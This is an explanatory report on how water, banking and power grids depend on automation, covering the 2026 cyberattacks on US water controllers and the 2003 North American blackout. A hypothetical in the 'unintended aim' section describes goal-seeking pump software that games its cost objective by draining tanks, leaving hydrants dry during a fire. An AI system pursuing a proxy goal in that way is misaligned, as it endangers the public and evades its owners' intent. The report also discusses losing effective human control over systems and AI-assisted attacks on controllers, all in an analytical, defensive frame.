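# Dependence on automated systems for water, banking and energy, and whether it makes them dangerous

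## What it means for a society to depend on automated systems

An automated system is equipment or software that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Such systems fill a town's water tanks, match electricity supply to demand, and move money between bank accounts. Many are small industrial computers that repeat a fixed program and use no artificial intelligence. A society's dependence on an automated system is how much of a service people would lose if the system stopped, and for how long.

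Water and banking also depend on electricity. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction to the power grid, lists finance, communications, transport, and food and water supply among the things that need reliable power. Without power, electric pumps stop and banks cannot read their own records. The danger depends largely on what people could do once the automation stopped, which in turn depends on how the automation normally works.

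### How the three services run

A water pump station has the basic parts of an automated system, arranged in what engineers call a control loop. *SP 800-82r3* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial equipment, describes the steps. A sensor measures something physical, such as the pressure in a water main. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator (a valve, switch or motor) makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves or switches. Remote sites may have a similar device, a remote terminal unit, which also reports to a control centre.

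Operators in the control centre watch and command many controllers through software and screens usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre collects readings from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, sends out new set points and receives alarms. The operator therefore seldom runs a pump directly, but chooses the pressure that the pumps should hold and steps in when something looks wrong. Because the controller on site runs the local process, a town can still have water for a while after the control centre loses its screens, though nobody there can see how the system is running.

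The electricity grid has the same parts, but they have to work much faster. Customers use electricity the instant that generators produce it, so supply and demand must always match. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, describes each of the continent's four grids as a single large machine, with all the generators turning in step. The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second. Too little supply slows the machine, and too much speeds it up.

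When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency falls and several defences act in turn. The heavy spinning parts of the remaining generators release some of their stored energy, which requires no controller. Within the first few seconds, governors, which NERC compares to cruise control in a car, raise the output of other plants. If the frequency still falls to a preset value, automatic switches called relays cut off blocks of customers, some within a fraction of a second. These defences only stop the fall. Control software, which typically collects readings every two to six seconds, then brings the frequency back to normal over the following minutes, and human dispatchers make further adjustments.

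Other relays detect short circuits. According to *Power Systems Protection*, an overview from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a relay and its circuit breaker can isolate a faulty section in as little as one to three cycles, or 17 to 50 thousandths of a second on a grid running at 60 cycles per second.

The main part of a bank's payment system is its ledger, a database of how much each customer holds. When someone sends money from a phone, the bank's software checks who is asking, whether the balance covers the sum and whether the payment looks like fraud, then deducts the sum from the sender's balance. A payment network carries the instruction to the recipient's bank, which adds the sum to its own ledger, and the two banks settle what they owe each other, often through accounts at the central bank. The computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson, in *America's hidden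 national security vulnerability* (2026), notes that many American transactions pass through the Federal Reserve, so trouble in one part of that system may delay payments. A bank may also rent its computers from a cloud supplier, a company that runs data centres for many customers. Bank staff monitor these systems, much as operators monitor a water plant, and approve very few payments themselves.

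### What people could still do by hand

Pumps are easy to run without automatic control. *Control Equipment*, an undated engineering note from the University of Kentucky, describes a typical pump station as having a local panel with a switch marked remote and local. In the local position, the switch disconnects the pump from the automatic controller, and an operator runs it with start and stop buttons. The panel often shows flow and pressure too, so the operator can judge what the pump is doing. Pressure valves are just as easy to manage. If the controller or its communications fail, the motor that adjusts the valve stays where it was. An operator can then change the pressure setting by holding down a button, which typically moves it by only about one pound per square inch each second, slowly enough for a person to keep up.

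The switch is only part of a manual fallback, which consists of the staff, skills, equipment and procedures that let people run a service when its automation is unavailable. A utility with forty unattended stations and six operators has too few people for much of a fallback, even with a switch at every station. *Virtual National Cyber Drill* (2026), a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, invited water utilities to spend two hours on 8 July 2026 working with little or no remote SCADA access, email or internet telephony. One stated purpose was to find gaps. Utilities could practise manual operation at their own plants or join a tabletop exercise, though talking through a manual start is much easier than carrying out forty of them.

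Whether people could take over from automation on the grid depends on the timescale. Dispatchers already make some adjustments over minutes, and could make more, but nobody can do the work of a protective relay. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light, even with a finger already on it and no doubt about which button to press. That is five times as long as the slower of the two relay figures. NIST says more generally that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary.

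Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, build this limit into a proposal for dividing infrastructure work between people and AI. They would let machines act alone where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from spreading, provided engineers have built in safeguards. During steady running and maintenance, a person would supervise and could override the machine. After a failure, a person would have to approve each high-consequence step in restoring service, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits for any machine. Dividing the work by task is useful because whether people could run a grid by hand depends on the task. They have time to use their judgement when restoring a grid, but not when protecting it.

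Clerks recorded transfers in paper books for centuries, but banks now handle too many payments to return to that method. A hypothetical bank with 5 million payments a day would need 10,000 clerks if each could enter 500. The clerks would also all need to know the current balances, which are in the ledger that has just failed. Jacobson likewise thinks American air travel would come to a halt if its 2.5 to 3 million daily passengers had to be processed on paper.

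NIST advises designing systems to step down in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. This works well for a pump, but the closest thing to a fallback for a relay is a second relay.

### How one fault reaches many people

A cascade is a small fault that becomes a large failure because each part that fails overloads or disables the next. In an example from NIST, the microwave network that carries a power company's SCADA signals breaks down. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance between supply and demand spreads across the grid, causing a blackout that affects oil and gas production, water treatment and sewage collection.

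FERC explains that utilities connected their networks partly to become more reliable, since a region that loses a power plant can draw on its neighbours. The same connections also let failures cascade between regions. Cutting them would protect each region from its neighbours' large failures, but it would also leave each region without outside help when it had smaller failures of its own.

A shared supplier is a company whose product or service many institutions rely on, so one fault reaches all of them without having to spread from one to the next. When the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update in July 2024, it disrupted thousands of organisations, including airlines with little connection beyond having bought the same product. Each airline might have looked well prepared on its own because a competitor could take its customers, but competitors using the same product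 were disrupted too.

### Three claims about danger

People who call this dependence dangerous may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that dependence makes failures more harmful. If every shop takes only electronic payments, an hour-long outage stops more trade than it would in a town where cash is widely used. Researchers can test this claim fairly directly against records of past failures.

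Another claim is that dependence makes a system hard to withdraw. If a water utility learns that its control software has a serious flaw, switching the software off before a replacement is ready would leave people without water. Withdrawing a system can cause serious harm even if the system has never failed. A good record probably increases that harm, because few organisations keep paying for a fallback they never use.

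The most serious claim is that dependence could end human control. This claim depends on the difference between formal control, which is the right to stop or change a system, and effective control, which is the ability to do so without unacceptable consequences. A government might keep every legal power over a system but never use those powers for fear of the consequences.

People have not necessarily lost control of an automated system just because withdrawing it would do serious harm. No grid operator could withdraw all its protective relays and keep the lights on, but engineers choose the relays' settings, test them and replace them one at a time. It would be odd to say that people have lost control of the electricity supply to relays. Control also depends on whether people can still change a system piece by piece, and whether they understand it well enough to know what to change.

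The worry about depending on machines is older than electronics. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, Samuel Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine at once. He added that if this was impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". At least half in jest, he was treating the inability to give up machines as proof of being controlled by them. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living underground in the care of one vast Machine. They abolish the respirators that let them visit the surface, "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole", and eventually the Mending Apparatus needs mending. They die when the Machine breaks down, having given up every means of living without it.

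### When automation raises the loss, and when it lowers it

Simple arithmetic helps with the claim about cost:

Expected yearly loss = failures per year × hours per failure × loss per hour

Suppose a water utility run largely by hand has ten failures a year, each lasting an hour and causing 1 unit of harm, where a unit is any fixed amount. After the utility automates, it has one failure a year, but each hour without service causes 2 units of harm because customers have come to rely on the better service.

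| Invented case | Failures per year | Hours per failure | Loss per hour | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely run by hand | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Automated, slow recovery | 1 | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Automated, fast recovery | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The automation is equally reliable in the last two rows, but it leaves the utility's customers nearly five times worse off if the failure lasts a full day and five times better off if operators restore the water within an hour. If the failure lasts five hours, customers are as well off as they were before automation. We therefore can't tell whether automation has made a service safer just by counting failures. A manual fallback can be worth having even if it is slow and clumsy, as long as it restores the water in less than five hours.

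Multiplying averages can understate the total loss, because long failures tend to do more damage per hour as tanks drain and backup generators run out of fuel. If one failure lasts 1 hour at 1 unit of loss an hour and another lasts 9 hours at 3 units an hour, the true loss is 28 units, but the averages (two failures, 5 hours, 2 units an hour) give only 20. A yearly figure can also be the same for very different patterns of failure. A ten-day failure once in twenty years, at 4 units an hour, averages 48 units a year, the same as the slow-recovery row, but all 960 units are lost in those ten days.

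### Accident, attack and unintended aim

The right values for the formula depend on what causes the failure. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish faults that begin inside a system, such as worn hardware, failing sensors and software defects, from external problems, including hostile interference. They add that the two can combine when outside pressure exploits an internal weakness.

Past failure rates are a weak guide to attacks. An accident may happen on a mild night, when an outage does little harm, and it does not interfere with repairs, whereas an attacker can choose the coldest evening of the year and target the backups to prolong the outage. Customers may not see any difference between the two. Jacobson describes airports returning to manual processing after a cyberattack in Europe in 2025, just as airlines had done after CrowdStrike's mistake the year before. A well-rehearsed fallback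 helps in both cases, as long as the attacker cannot reach it.

Software that searches for its own way to reach a goal may also pursue an aim that its owners did not intend. This differs from a wrong set point in a simple PLC, which is an accident because the PLC does exactly what somebody typed. Suppose a utility sets goal-seeking software to spend as little as possible on electricity for pumping, and it learns to leave the tanks almost empty every evening, when power is expensive. One evening there is a large fire, and the hydrants run dry. No alarm had sounded, because no equipment had failed and no intruder had got in. Restarting the software, which fixes many accidents, would bring back the same behaviour the next day. The owners have to correct the goal or take the software out of service. If nobody there can still schedule the pumps without it, they may have to leave it running while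 they look for the correction.

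## Water: the 2026 attacks on American pump and treatment controllers

In the last week of July 2026, attackers interfered with the controllers that run pumps and treatment equipment at water utilities in several American states. Dozens of utilities had much the same failure within days of each other, so the attacks show fairly directly how much people are harmed when automation they depend on stops working.

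### How the campaign unfolded

The attacks became public in Minnesota on Monday 27 July. At about 9.34 that morning, the small city of Braham announced that its water plant had gone offline for an unknown reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack' as FBI Joins Race*. By 11.25 the city had attributed the outage to a malicious attack on its operating computers and knew of at least four other communities with the same problem. South St. Paul, Maple Plain and Plymouth also reported disruptions. Later that week, state officials counted more than 30 affected community water systems and dated the attacks to 26 and 27 July.

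Officials counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had found evidence of malicious activity there, whether or not anybody had lost water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*.

On 30 July the FBI and EPA issued a joint notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July, and some of the attacks had degraded water operations. Also on 30 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged utilities to take their controllers off the public internet as soon as possible. Michigan officials then disclosed attacks on nine systems in their state, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

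The count of states rose to at least 12 in August. *When Water and Electricity Also Enter the Cyberwar*, a Persian-language article from the Iranian news site Tabnak, attributes that figure to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that published a study of the attacks on 18 August. Later that month, CISA gave the first national count by a federal agency. It had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

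Each agency counted something different, so these numbers do not show an attack growing from 30 utilities to 100. Minnesota counted water systems with evidence of an intrusion, and the FBI counted states it had received reports from. CISA counted exposed systems, and one utility can have several, so SecureWorld's headline may overstate the campaign's reach by calling them "utilities". Even if each of CISA's hundred systems belonged to a different utility, the attackers would have targeted about one in 500 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

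The attacks may have continued after July. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50...* (2026), a report about hacked ships, mentions a series of attacks in August on water treatment systems across the country.

### What the operators lost

The attackers typically changed each controller's password and its IP address, the number other machines on the network use to find it. The control room could then no longer reach the controller at its old address, and an engineer who did reach it couldn't log in to fix it. According to the FBI and EPA, operators lost the ability to monitor and control the equipment, and in some cases the equipment itself stopped working.

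The harm depended partly on what the hacked controller did. If it only reported the level in a tank, the pumps could carry on without it. If it ran the pumps, they might stop, or fail to stop when the tank was full. The two agencies list the controller's job among several factors that determined the harm, along with its model and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

A few intrusions went further. Staff at one or more organisations noticed discrepancies across several sites, then found that somebody had altered the programs on their controllers. In November the security company Palo Alto Networks published research by its Unit 42 team on the group it held responsible. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group could change both the control program and the values on operators' screens. Unit 42 cited reporting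 by CISA that attackers had rewritten safety logic and degraded alarms.

False readings are worse than none because an operator who sees a normal water level on the screen has no reason to drive out and check the tank, as they would if the screen were blank. Even a utility with enough staff to run the system by hand won't do so until somebody notices the problem another way.

The physical effects reported to the FBI included flooding and loss of pressure. CISA adds that the attacks led to "sustained manual operations" and boil-water notices, which tell customers to boil tap water before drinking it. Utilities often issue these notices as a precaution.

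### Why low pressure threatens health

Nearly all water networks leak, and normally the pressure inside the pipes makes them leak outwards. Groundwater presses on a pipe six feet below the water table with about 2.6 pounds per square inch, while the water inside might press outwards with 50. Clean water escapes through cracks and loose joints, which is wasteful but harmless to drinkers. If a pump stops and the pressure inside falls below 2.6, untreated groundwater seeps in, along with anything a nearby sewer has leaked into the soil. Dirty water can also flow back into the network from a customer's premises, for instance through a hose left in a pond.

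Utilities add chlorine to the water to deal with small amounts of contamination, but they cannot be sure it will be enough. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, so a utility that has lost pressure usually tells people to boil their water before it knows whether the water is contaminated. Boiling kills germs but does not remove chemicals.

The notices issued during the 2026 campaign show that the attackers had affected water pressure, but not that anyone drank contaminated water. Officials in some towns issued them as a precaution, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. WaterWorld found no reports of contamination in the Minnesota communities it described.

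### How utilities ran the water by hand

Water service continued in most of the places that gave details. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports that South St. Paul's public works staff switched to manual operation on the Monday morning and had no interruption to water or wastewater services. In Braham, workers noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. Most of these accounts come from the utilities, which have good reason to reassure their customers but could not easily hide a water outage.

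Braham's customers noticed nothing because the tower typically holds enough water for about two days. The staff used only about 3 percent of that time. A grid operator has no such reserve. A tower also provides pressure without a pump. Water standing 115 feet above the street produces about 50 pounds per square inch by its weight alone.

The city was also lucky that workers found the fault before any automated alert reached them, and it believed the pump had been off for only a short time. If the pump had stopped on a Friday night, with the tower half empty and the alarm disabled, the city would have had a day or less to respond, and most of that time might have passed while people were asleep.

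Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, had switched to manual operation on a larger scale two years before. Staff discovered a cybersecurity incident at the city's water treatment plant on Sunday 22 September 2024 and ran the plant manually as a precaution while they dealt with it. The city said that the water remained safe and service was not disrupted. The case bears on whether people can withdraw an automated system, as well as whether they can survive its failure, because the staff chose to stop relying on automation they no longer trusted. Customers kept their water, so the burden fell mainly on the people who had to do the work by hand.

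That work is tedious, and much of it is arithmetic. An automatic plant adjusts its chlorine pump whenever the flow of water changes. By hand, an operator reads the flow meter and works out the dose:

Pounds of chlorine per day = millions of gallons per day × dose in milligrams per litre × 8.34

Treating 2 million gallons a day at a dose of 2 milligrams per litre takes about 33 pounds of the chemical a day. If demand doubles and nobody changes the setting, the water gets half the intended dose. The operator also has to read tank levels, start and stop pumps, take samples and record everything, then repeat it all a few hours later.

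A plant that normally has somebody on duty for 40 hours a week needs staff there for all 168 hours when it runs by hand. The additional 128 hours amount to more than three full-time jobs. A small utility can cover them with overtime for a week or two, but the people working the overtime are usually the same ones who repair burst mains.

Remote sites take even more labour. The utility described earlier has forty unattended stations and six operators. If each visit takes 15 minutes of driving and 10 minutes of work, one round of all the stations takes nearly 17 hours. Six people working ordinary weeks have about 34 hours a day between them, enough for two rounds and no other work. Each station would then run unwatched for about 12 hours between visits, which is acceptable for a large tank but too long for a small one that fills in three hours.

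Manual operation therefore protected customers well in 2026, but mainly where the utility had stored water, had few sites or could restore automation quickly, as Braham could with its good backup. CISA advises every utility to keep a clean copy of its controllers' programs in case an attacker locks the utility out. The FBI and EPA warn staff to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. They also recommend that utilities routinely test their standby equipment and practise manual operation, since operators who seldom run a plant by hand may be slow when they have to.

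### Why the controllers were on the internet

The people who put a town's pumps on the public internet usually had ordinary reasons. A small utility may have a well on one side of town, a water tower on the other and sewage pumps in between. Before remote access, somebody had to drive to each site to read a gauge. A controller with a cellular modem can send the reading to a phone, and the same connection lets an outside technician fix a fault without a long drive. Tabnak lists remote access, online monitoring, cheaper repairs and central management as the reasons industrial operators connected equipment that was designed for steady work rather than for the internet.

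A utility can also be unaware that a modem is there. SecureWorld reports that the systems in CISA's July count were most commonly controllers wired directly to a cellular modem. CISA warns that operators, vendors or system integrators (contractors who design and install control systems) may have fitted such modems without documenting them. A utility's security staff can then scan its network and find nothing wrong, because the modem does not connect through that network. Even large utilities with good security therefore had reason to check for undocumented modems.

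Integrators also let attackers reach many towns with one method. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties. A small integrator with fifty customers is a shared supplier, like CrowdStrike on a very local scale. If it installs the same weak setup everywhere, an attacker who works out how to get into one town's system can get into the rest. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, advised utilities to contact their integrators and pass on the federal alert.

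Simultaneous attacks also weaken the manual fallback. A town that has lost its controls can normally call its integrator and borrow operators from its neighbours. When more than 30 systems in one state have trouble in two days, the neighbours need their own operators and the integrator has a queue. Thirty towns may each have a manual fallback that looks adequate on paper but relies on the same few technicians.

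Utilities can remove the most obvious danger without giving up remote access. CISA advises putting a gateway or a virtual private network between the controller and the internet, so that a stranger can't reach the controller directly but staff can still check a tank from home. Utilities could not comfortably do without the whole system, but they can remove this unsafe part of it at modest cost.

### The earlier cases

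The 2026 campaign had a close precedent. On 25 November 2023, attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line belonging to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh. An alarm alerted the authority's staff, who switched to manual control. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the attack as part of a global and probably opportunistic campaign.

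The group, which called itself CyberAv3ngers, seems to have cared more about who made the controller than about which town used it. The manufacturer was Unitronics, an Israeli company, and the message the attackers left on victims' screens declared Israeli-made equipment a legal target. The FBI and its partner agencies later tied the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces. A utility can therefore become a target in a foreign conflict because of equipment it bought years earlier for unrelated reasons.

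In January 2024, somebody remotely accessed the water control system in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000, and made a tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took the system offline and ran it manually. The town lost some water but kept its service. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video that appeared to show it operating the controls of Texan water systems.

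The Oldsmar case sounds much more frightening than the others, but it may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the Florida city's treatment plant saw the set point for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from 100 parts per million to 11,100. A little lye makes water less corrosive, but large amounts can cause burns. The operator immediately changed the setting back. Three days later the county sheriff announced that a hacker had raised it remotely, and for two years people cited Oldsmar as an attempt to poison an American town by hacking.

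In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee's mistake had probably caused the incident. The FBI said that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started it. The incident is therefore poor evidence about attackers, but it does show bad control-system design, because the software accepted a 111-fold increase in a dangerous chemical. A fixed upper limit on the dose would have blocked the change whether a hacker or an employee made it. The sheriff said at the time that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the change.

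In all four towns, staff soon noticed something wrong and could work without the automation, or at least override it. None of the towns lost its water supply. This counts against the idea that any interference with an automated water system leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could do, because people discovered these cases through an alarm, an overflow, a moving number on a screen or a precautionary announcement. IntelFusions describes CyberAv3ngers as shifting from defacing screens in 2023 to changing control programs in 2026, and we can learn rather little about a group that is improving from four mild incidents.

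### Who was responsible

Investigators suspected Iran early on. The United States was at war with Iran, and federal agencies had already warned about similar attacks in a joint advisory. A copy on the American Hospital Association's website, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 23 July, three days before the attacks in Minnesota began.

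Officials publicly expressed only suspicions about who was responsible. In the first week, CBS News reported that investigators were also considering whether somebody had imitated Iranian hackers to inflame the conflict. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reported that a memo sent to water utilities mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence. Minnesota had not established that one attacker was behind every incident.

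*Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a CSIS study (Musheno, 2026), named Iran in its title and described the attacks as months in the making. According to Tabnak, the study acknowledged that there was still no official and definite attribution of all the incidents to the Iranian state. Tabnak also notes that CyberAv3ngers had claimed some of the activity. It distinguishes the group's claim from a government's finding, which is sensible because hackers have an obvious motive to claim attacks that frighten people.

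Unit 42's research in November is the most detailed public case against the group. Working with Siemens, Unit 42 traced rented servers that the attackers had assembled and rotated over 18 months. The attackers had leased some of them more than two years before the government exposed the campaign. If that is right, the July attacks were not a prank or improvised revenge. But this is one company's judgement about the group's wider activity, and it doesn't prove who entered each plant in Minnesota. NPR reported the same month that American officials and outside experts believed Iranian hackers were responsible. In December, Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* still listed Iranian involvement in the Minnesota attacks as suspected.

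On balance, the evidence suggests that an Iranian-linked group carried out at least a large part of the campaign. The attackers' identity matters less to a water utility than to a diplomat, because a controller whose password can be guessed is open to hackers from any country.

### The AI-generated script

In August five federal agencies warned of a related threat to a widely used family of Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts for getting into the controllers. The scripts resembled legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change what was on a controller. The agencies, which did not name a culprit, judged that the attackers were probably still scouting targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption.

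The FBI had seen the July intrusions only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and the agencies said the Siemens activity was at an earlier stage, so this warning is not evidence that AI caused the July attacks. Axios linked the Siemens activity to the attacks more closely, saying the script targeted a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. That is true of programmable logic controllers in general but, by the FBI's account, not of the Siemens models.

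The experts Axios interviewed thought AI had changed who could carry out such attacks more than it had changed the attacks themselves. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said an attacker might once have had to buy the same controller or study its manuals. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said AI reduces the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. The five agencies said much the same, and added that AI can help attackers adapt when defenders respond. Mueller also had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind a reported intrusion at a British power plant.

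Some evidence suggests that CyberAv3ngers in particular has taken an interest in AI. Head Topics' *The Role of AI in Iran's Cyberattacks on Global Infrastructure*, a Persian summary of later Axios reporting, says that the security company Recorded Future watched the group for about nine months and saw signs of a move towards organised use of AI. It adds that in 2024 OpenAI blocked accounts that Iranian-linked hackers had used to research industrial equipment. Much of this expert opinion comes from companies that sell protection against hackers and benefit when customers worry about AI, although the federal agencies sell no such products.

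The July attackers needed little AI. According to Unit 42, the group used no custom malicious software and probably connected with the ordinary programs that engineers use. AI adds nothing when a controller is left open to intruders, but it can help them break into protected controllers, and it can increase the number of people who try. If 10 groups in the world knew enough to interfere with a pump controller and AI raised that number to 100, the controllers would be no weaker, but a utility that had relied on its own obscurity would lose most of its protection.

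### The dispute over federal rules

Water utilities in the United States have few binding security duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to write an emergency plan. It does not require particular protections, such as keeping controllers off the internet. Most American community water systems are too small to fall under the law, including the one in Braham, which has fewer than 2,000 residents.

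In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, with support from two associations of water utilities. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new requirement without following the proper procedure for making rules. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold that July, and the agency withdrew it in October, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa.

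The 2026 attacks revived the argument. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported growing support for stricter oversight and more money. In 2024, Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas had proposed that an independent body develop water-security standards under the EPA's supervision. He modeled the proposal on the electricity grid, where NERC writes security standards that grid companies must follow. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that had fought the EPA's policy, supported this approach because utilities would help write the rules.

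The case for a national minimum rests largely on how basic the failures were. The government published advice on exposed controllers after Aliquippa, but more than two years later CISA found over a hundred exposed systems under attack in a single month. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Axios that guidance and advisories alone would not keep pace with attackers. The EPA has told utilities that improvements often involve changes in procedure rather than expensive equipment, so even systems with limited technical resources can make them. A town's weak security can also harm people elsewhere if attackers use it to practise on a setup that an integrator has installed in other towns.

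Opponents have a good point that small utilities may lack the staff to comply with new rules. WaterWorld notes that smaller utilities have limited cybersecurity resources, and the operator who would fill in the compliance forms may also be the person who tests the chlorine. Unfunded rules could take that person away from more urgent problems, such as old pipes. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Axios that recent federal cuts to cybersecurity resources and uncertain grants had left communities more vulnerable. Detailed rules also become outdated. Gallagher complained that defence moves at the speed of budget cycles and multiyear legislation, which supports having something stronger than advice but also gives reason to doubt that Congress could keep a technical standard up to date.

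These objections apply much more strongly to a long list of controls than to a short one. A short list could require that nobody can reach a controller directly from the internet, that the utility keeps a clean copy of its programs, and that staff run the system by hand once a year. The 2026 attacks support each requirement fairly directly, and none depends on predicting what attackers will do next. For a place like Braham, the annual exercise would be the most expensive of the three, at perhaps a day or two of overtime. It would also show the city how long the water in its tower lasts in a dry July, when people water their lawns.

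## Electricity: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Grid operators have no equivalent of Braham's water tower, so they have much less time to deal with a fault. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power roughly an hour after the first important line failed. On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power less than 90 seconds after the trouble became serious. Both blackouts were accidents, and official investigators later reconstructed them almost second by second.

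### North America, 14 August 2003

Grid operators try to run the grid so that losing any one line or power station would not overload the others. They check this with two kinds of software. A state estimator turns scattered measurements into one consistent model of the grid, and a contingency analysis removes each line or generator from the model in turn to find what would overload. Two organisations should have been making these checks in northern Ohio. The utility FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

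According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), MISO's model went wrong at about 12.15 pm because it still listed a failed line as working. An analyst corrected the error and had good results by 1.07 pm. While looking for it, he had turned off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes, and he went to lunch without turning it back on.

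MISO's staff noticed the problem at about 2.40 pm. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and failed, and the model also showed that line as working. An engineer suspected at 3.09 pm that the line was out, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. The staff took another 20 minutes to phone the neighbouring coordinator and learn that it had failed. The software returned to normal at 4.04 pm, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

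FirstEnergy had similar software, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. Its staff knew voltages were low, and from 1.13 pm an operator was phoning power stations to ask for help raising them. At 1.31 pm a 597-megawatt generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie shut down, so the company had to import more power from further away. By 3 pm it was importing about a fifth of the 12,080 megawatts its customers were using. The grid could cope with that as long as no other generator or line went out of service.

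### The silent alarm failure

Shortly after 2.14 pm the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. A control room receives far more readings than anyone can watch, so operators rely on software to sound an alarm when a switch opens or a measurement passes its limit. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn operators that this software had failed, so their screens looked the same as they would have if the grid had been running normally.

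Programmers call the underlying fault a race condition. If two clerks who share a record card write on it at the same time instead of taking turns, they overwrite each other's half-finished entries, and the next person to read the card finds nonsense. Similarly, two programs in FirstEnergy's system wrote to the same piece of memory at once. The alarm program then got stuck on one alarm while new ones piled up behind it.

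The Register (2004) reported that the two programs could collide only within a window of a few milliseconds. Engineers at GE Energy, which had supplied the software, took about eight weeks to find the error, and had to slow the program down while feeding it alarms to do so. FirstEnergy had been using the system since 1995. The alarms had failed before, but the company said they had never failed in this way.

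A backup computer was available but did not help. When the main server failed at 2.41 pm, all its programs, including the stuck alarm program, moved automatically to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup computer protects against broken hardware, but it runs the same faulty software. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 3.08 pm and saw that its programs were running. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped.

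GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that its software had caused the blackout, arguing that the operators still had access to accurate information. This is true but a weak defence. The system kept collecting valid measurements, but to use them the operators would have had to search through many screens by hand, repeatedly, and they had no reason to do so while they thought the alarms were working. For part of the afternoon, the screens also took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three.

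### Three lines and many phone calls

Between 3.05 and 3.42 pm FirstEnergy lost three of the large lines that supplied the Cleveland area. The Task Force found that the lines failed because trees beneath them had grown too tall, although people often say that the lines were overloaded and sagged. Hot, heavily used wires do sag, but the first line was carrying only 44 percent of the power it could safely carry when it touched a tree. The next two were at 88 and 93 percent of their emergency limits, partly because they had taken over the power from the lines already lost. FirstEnergy cleared its trees every five years, which was normal for the industry. A crew working near the second line saw the contact but reported the wrong line.

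The operators had no alarms, but they received reports of trouble by telephone. At 2.32 pm a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called to ask about a line between the two companies that had briefly cut out. FirstEnergy's operator saw no sign of it. The neighbour called again at 3.19 pm and got the same answer. Staff at the Perry nuclear power station rang three times, the last to warn that it was close to shutting down. For much of this time the operators thought the trouble must be on somebody else's system.

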